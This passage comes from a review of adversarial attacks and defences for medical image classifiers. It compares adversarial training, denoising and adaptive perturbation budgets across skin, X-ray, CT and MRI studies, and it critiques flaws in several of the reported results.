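| Clean accuracy with RTDA | Not reduced | Not reduced | Slightly reduced |

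RTDA was usually second-best at each task, and the methods that beat it at one were often poor at the other. On ultrasound at the largest budget, RTDA stayed above 70% accuracy while RobustAugMix fell to about 30%. On X-rays, adversarial training withstood attacks best but was sensitive to natural changes in contrast. Changing the contrast shifts pixel values across whole regions of the image together, by much more than the small budgets used in training.

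The attack budgets appear to be Euclidean lengths, although Martínez-Martínez and colleagues don't state how they measured them. They are not levels out of 255. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 2 would allow every value in a colour X-ray image of the size used to change by about 1.3 of those levels. On mammograms, even the ordinary network stayed above 50% up to a budget of 5. The researchers suggest that attacks are harder to compute at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, but the 20-step attack may have been too weak.

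The test of natural variation was also narrow. It measured the Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true answer) on images with higher contrast, and for ultrasound also lower contrast, but not on images with added noise, blur or compression. RTDA and three of the other methods had used contrast changes in training, so they were tested on a kind of change already in their training data. On MedMNIST-C, leaving the tested category of corruption out of training cut the benefit by more than half.

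## Failures on skin and radiology images, and the comparison with adversarial training

Few tests of denoising on medical images used an attack computed against the whole defended system. Researchers regularly test adversarial training with such attacks, because the defence is in the classifier's parameters, and the classifier usually keeps some of its accuracy. They therefore use adversarial training as the standard for judging denoising and feature alignment, although its results on medical images vary widely.

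### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the loss small on the worst permitted version of each image. Dong and colleagues write this as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\left(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\right)\right]$$

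Here E is the average over images x and labels y, and δ is noise that changes no pixel by more than ε. The training program alternates between the two parts, attacking each batch of images, usually with several steps of PGD, and then adjusting θ to reduce the loss on the attacked images. It computes a new attack for the next batch because the network has changed.

Training on random noise replaces the maximum in this formula with a random draw, which usually does far less harm. In a real network, PGD only approximates the maximum, but unlike random noise, it searches in harmful directions.

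The search takes time because each step of the attack needs its own gradient. In tests by Dong and colleagues, one pass through the skin photographs of ISIC 2017 took 65.1 seconds with adversarial training and 17.3 seconds without. For networks that outline lesions, it took 148.5 seconds with adversarial training and 13.8 seconds without. Only training is slower, and the finished classifier runs as fast as one trained without attacks.

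The other cost is clean accuracy. Some faint patterns help with diagnosis but are easy for an attacker to alter, and adversarial training teaches the network to rely on them less. Dong and colleagues measured the exchange with a ResNet-18 that distinguished three skin diagnoses and trained at a budget of 8 levels. Its clean accuracy fell from 60.0% to 52.0%. The table gives accuracy without and with adversarial training under AutoAttack, under an attack that only queries the model (Square Attack), and under PGD noise transferred from a MobileNetV2:

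| Budget, in levels | AutoAttack | Query attack | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5% → 47.9% | 19.3% → 48.0% | 58.5% → 51.9% |
| 2 | 2.4% → 43.7% | 6.0% → 44.4% | 55.6% → 51.5% |
| 4 | 0.8% → 35.5% | 1.6% → 37.9% | 50.4% → 50.5% |
| 8 | 0.1% → 20.9% | 0.5% → 23.5% | 38.5% → 47.5% |

The query attack broke the undefended classifier almost completely, though like the transfer attack it needs no access to the classifier's parameters. Judged by the transfer results alone, the undefended classifier would seem fairly robust, and adversarial training would seem harmful at small perturbation budgets.

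The defence protects against attacks but produces a poor classifier. Ordinary moles make up about two-thirds of ISIC 2017, so always answering "mole" would probably score higher than every accuracy in the table, unless Dong and colleagues balanced the classes. HAT, another version of adversarial training, kept 57.1% accuracy on clean images but only 12.5% under AutoAttack at 8 levels.

On chest X-rays from ChestX-ray14, by contrast, adversarial training raised the AUC on clean images (in per cent, where guessing scores 50) from 71.0 to 71.4 when training at 8 levels and to 73.6 when training at 4. Dong and colleagues suggest that X-rays resemble one another so closely that small changes act as useful extra training data. Training at 8 levels also raised the AUC under PGD, from 23.3 to 67.1 at one level and from 11.7 to 35.5 at 8 levels, though 35.5 is still worse than guessing.

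Changes to the network may also reduce the loss of accuracy on clean images. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* describes dual batch normalisation, which rescales features using separate averages for clean and adversarial images. Dong and colleagues report that this improved robustness without lowering clean accuracy. However, it is unclear which averages to use at diagnosis, when nobody knows whether an image has been attacked.

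### Five architectures on skin photographs

Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, compared five networks on 3,297 ISIC photographs labelled benign or malignant, and kept 660 of them for testing. They trained each network normally and then adversarially, with a budget of 2 levels, and attacked it with a budget of 4 levels. They call the attack AutoAttack but ran only two of its four parts, so the full version might have lowered the accuracies further.

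The table shows each measure before and after adversarial training. The share of malignant lesions found follows from the reported accuracy and F1 score, given that about 300 of the test photographs show malignant lesions:

| | Clean accuracy | Malignant lesions found, clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 88.9% → 60.2% | 90% → 25% | 0.0% → 27.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 89.6% → 70.2% | 87% → 37% | 0.3% → 47.0% |
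| MobileNetV2 | 85.2% → 70.2% | 82% → 36% | 0.0% → 0.2% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 88.0% → 46.5% | 88% → 83% | 0.0% → 7.4% |
| ConvNeXt | 87.7% → 82.3% | 93% → 87% | 12.7% → 73.8% |

MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B2 are lightweight networks, designed to run quickly on small devices. Even after adversarial training, their accuracy under attack was only 0–7%, the paper's headline figure. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers. Neethunath and colleagues conclude that architecture largely determines whether a skin classifier can be defended, and they suspect that simplified filters make the lightweight networks harder to defend.

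Something else seems to have gone wrong in training. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under a well-designed attack cannot exceed clean accuracy. Yet the adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 60.2% on clean images and 82.7% under FGSM, and EfficientNet-B2 scored 46.5% and 80.8%. Their AUCs on clean images were 0.45 and 0.39, which is worse than guessing. A likely explanation is label leaking, a known fault. The attack computes its noise from the correct diagnosis, so a network trained on attacked images can learn to infer the diagnosis from the noise and then do badly on images without it.

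Other studies defended lightweight networks with more success. In the benchmark by Dong and colleagues, an adversarially trained MobileNetV2 kept 23.2% accuracy on three skin diagnoses under the full AutoAttack at 8 levels, twice the budget that reduced accuracy to 0.2% here. Size did help, as a much larger Wide-ResNet kept 31.8%.

But *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* reports the opposite for some images. Under PGD, an 8-layer ResNet was more accurate than a 50-layer one on skin photographs (82.4% against 74.9%) and chest X-rays (82.1% against 61.1%), but less accurate on OCT scans (47.3% against 68.0%). ConvNeXt's result is promising, but it comes from a single training run on one collection. The gap between ConvNeXt and the other networks is also hard to interpret because those networks had faults.

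### A separate budget for each image

A fixed budget treats an obvious melanoma and a borderline one alike. For the borderline case, the attack may push the image so far over the decision boundary that training on it distorts the boundary and lowers clean accuracy. Li, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Perturbation-Adaptive Adversarial Training on Medical Image Classification*, therefore set the budget image by image. Their program measures how much the attack raises the loss on each image, ΔL, and compares it with the average for the batch. It then shrinks or enlarges the budget by

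$$\gamma = \epsilon\,\frac{\left|\Delta L - \Delta L_{avg}\right|}{\Delta L_{avg}}$$

If the attack raised an image's loss by more than the average, the image counts as fragile and its budget shrinks by γ. Otherwise its budget grows by γ. A second penalty is meant to bring the output probabilities for the clean and attacked images closer together, much as stability training does. As printed, the formula would push them further apart, so its sign is probably a misprint.

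Li and colleagues tested the method on three diagnoses from HAM10000 (melanoma, benign keratosis and ordinary moles), with 299 test images of each, so guessing would score 33%. These are averages over six networks, three of them lightweight:

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.0% | 12.2% |
| Adversarial, fixed budget | 69.1% | 62.3% |
| Half clean, half adversarial | 70.2% | 59.8% |
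| Adaptive budget | 70.7% | 64.7% |

Most of the protection comes from adversarial training. The adaptive budget adds about 2 points to each column, which is less than the margin of error of about 3 points for one network on 897 images. Accuracy was the same after 20 and 50 attack steps, a good sign that more steps would not have lowered it further.

However, the attack was weak. Its budget was a Euclidean length of 0.3, which, if pixels run from 0 to 1, corresponds to changing every value in a 224×224 colour photograph by about 0.2 on the usual 0–255 scale. The three lightweight networks held up almost as well as the larger ones (61.4% against 63.1% with a fixed budget), but only at this small budget.

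### CT, mammography and brain MRI

Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021), in *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models*, carried out the most cited comparison of cancer images. They trained a VGG-16 network on each of three tasks: recognising malignant nodules in lung CT, malignant lesions in mammograms, and metastases in brain MRI. The collections contained 2,600, 1,696 and 4,000 lesions. Half the images in each showed cancer, so guessing would score 50%. The attack was PGD with ten steps:

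| | CT | Mammography | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 75.4% | 76.4% | 93.6% |
| ε = 0.002 | 26.9% | 27.7% | 24.3% |
| ε = 0.004 | 25.6% | 23.9% | 6.4% |
| ε = 0.002, after adversarial training | 67.7% | 63.4% | 87.2% |

On the usual pixel scale from 0 to 1, a perturbation budget of 0.004 is about one 8-bit intensity level, and 0.002 is about half a level. The abstract gives the falls in accuracy at 0.004 alongside the recoveries at 0.002, so a reader could easily assume that both were measured at the same budget. Joel and colleagues note that the adversarially trained networks did not regain their original accuracy and that the protection weakened as the budget grew.

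All three classifiers failed almost completely at a noise level of 0.004, so the figures don't show that the MRI classifier is the most fragile, although it appears to be. Each accuracy is within about one percentage point of 100 minus the clean accuracy, and for MRI the match is exact (93.6 and 6.4). With two possible answers, this happens when the attack reverses every answer, which makes the wrong ones right. The program apparently computed the noise from the classifier's own answer rather than from the correct diagnosis. An attacker who knew the diagnosis could have left the existing errors alone and reduced accuracy to about zero.

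The same fault would make the figures after adversarial training too high, because some of the images counted as correct may be ones the model misclassified before the attack. The size of this effect depends on how many wrong answers the attack changed to correct ones.

Joel and colleagues also used adversarial attacks to improve accuracy on clean images. They measured how small a change would alter the classifier's prediction for each image, and removed the most sensitive 20%. Accuracy on the remaining images rose to 81.3% for CT, 80.1% for mammography and 98.8% for MRI. A hospital could send the sensitive images to radiologists, who would then have to read a fifth of the scans.

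Adversarial training has not always helped in medicine. Joel and colleagues cite a study by Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto in which it generally failed to make classifiers of skin photographs, OCT scans and chest X-rays more robust. They suggest that differences in the training procedure, such as whether it uses one attack step or several, explain the mixed results.

### What an attacker can hide or guess

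Several defences assume that an attack produces unusual features. Yao, He and colleagues explain why ordinary attacks do so in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks* (2020). In a network that chooses between two diagnoses, the gradient of the loss with respect to a feature in the last hidden layer depends on the difference between the two weights that the final layer gives that feature. These weights stay fixed during the attack, so each step pushes the features in the same direction. The features cross the decision boundary and continue into a region where those of clean images almost never lie.

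An attacker can evade detectors that rely on a network's features. Yao and colleagues modelled the range of features that clean images of the wrong class produce at each layer. They added a term to the attack that pulls the altered image's features towards the most typical values in that range. On retinal photographs and chest X-rays, the attack still changed the diagnosis, and detectors mostly failed to recognise it, though they had recognised ordinary attacks almost perfectly. It also evaded most detectors when the attacker knew the network's architecture but not its parameters.

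This undermines any defence that looks for abnormal features or moves them towards normal ones, because the altered X-ray's features already resemble those of a typical image with the wrong diagnosis. It is weaker evidence against feature alignment, which compares each noisy image with its own original. The camouflaged image's features can be typical of clean images but still far from those of its original. Yao and colleagues did not attack a classifier trained with feature alignment.

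Black-box tests instead assume that the attacker's substitute model is about as good as the researcher's. In transfer tests by Bortsova and colleagues, the attack's strength depended on the substitute's architecture, training images and starting parameters. When both models were pretrained on ImageNet, the attack reduced a chest X-ray classifier's AUC from 0.78 to 0.31 if their architectures matched and to 0.50 if they did not. On eye photographs and chest X-rays, the attack was also weaker when the substitute had fewer training images. A test with a poorly matched substitute can therefore understate the risk, since a real attacker might have a closer match.

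An attacker may be able to guess a classifier's design and training data without much difficulty, because developers often start from the same public networks and train on the same public collections. Bortsova and colleagues advise developers not to rely only on these standard components and to keep design details private, as well as using a defence. They also recommend testing against a range of substitute models, but most medical tests of denoisers used only one or two.

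### Three kinds of failure

A defence can fail against an attacker who knows about it and computes noise against the whole system. HGD failed this way on everyday photographs. A defence can also reduce accuracy on clean images or lose diagnostic detail, either by erasing fine structure from the image or by training the classifier to ignore it. It can also protect unevenly, so that overall accuracy stays high while the classifier misses most cases of one disease.

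| | Skin | Radiology |
|---|---|---|
| Defence-aware attacker | Documented for adversarial training. No clear test of denoisers, purification or the neighbour loss | Documented for adversarial training, denoising inside the network and feature-based detectors. No clear test of denoisers in front of the classifier |
| Lost accuracy or detail | Documented for purification (13 points) and adversarial training (3 to 42 points) | Small or absent with adversarial training on chest X-rays. Loss of specific detail untested |
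| Uneven protection | Documented on clean images after adversarial training. Untested for denoisers | Documented for one denoiser on COVID-19 X-rays. Otherwise largely untested |

Adversarial training looks weak on skin photographs partly because researchers tested it with defence-aware attacks, whereas the higher figures for purification come from attacks that apparently did not take the purification step into account. In radiology, Shi and colleagues did attack the defended network, and at one attack level sparsity denoising kept about half as much accuracy as adversarial training.

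A fall in clean accuracy also doesn't show which detail was lost. A denoiser might preserve the outline of a lung but smooth away a hairline fracture or the tiny calcium deposits in a mammogram. If the test set had few such cases, average accuracy would barely change. No study appears to have asked radiologists or dermatologists to look for specific signs in denoised images.

Uneven protection is the least studied of the three. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the ISIC benchmark classified 60% of clean photographs correctly but detected only a quarter of the malignant lesions. EfficientNet-B2 made the opposite error, calling about 84% of the benign lesions malignant. Li and colleagues report that their adaptive budget made accuracy more even across the three lesion types, with and without an attack. This is reassuring, because shrinking the budget for fragile images could have left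 the hardest diagnosis with the least protection.

When Kansal and colleagues moved their denoiser to a second classifier for COVID-19 X-rays, that classifier identified no cases of COVID-19 or pneumonia under attack. Most other radiology results are averages. Dong and colleagues used adversarial images to fine-tune a model that learns from X-rays and their text reports, then tested it on collections it had not seen. Under attack, the best version had an AUC of 0.694 on CheXpert and 0.505, close to guessing, on PadChest, which has 192 diseases, many of them rare. Its AUC on clean PadChest images was only 0.627, so the low score may mostly reflect how hard rare diseases are to recognise. Separate results for each disease, on clean and attacked images, would distinguish this difficulty from the effect of the attack.
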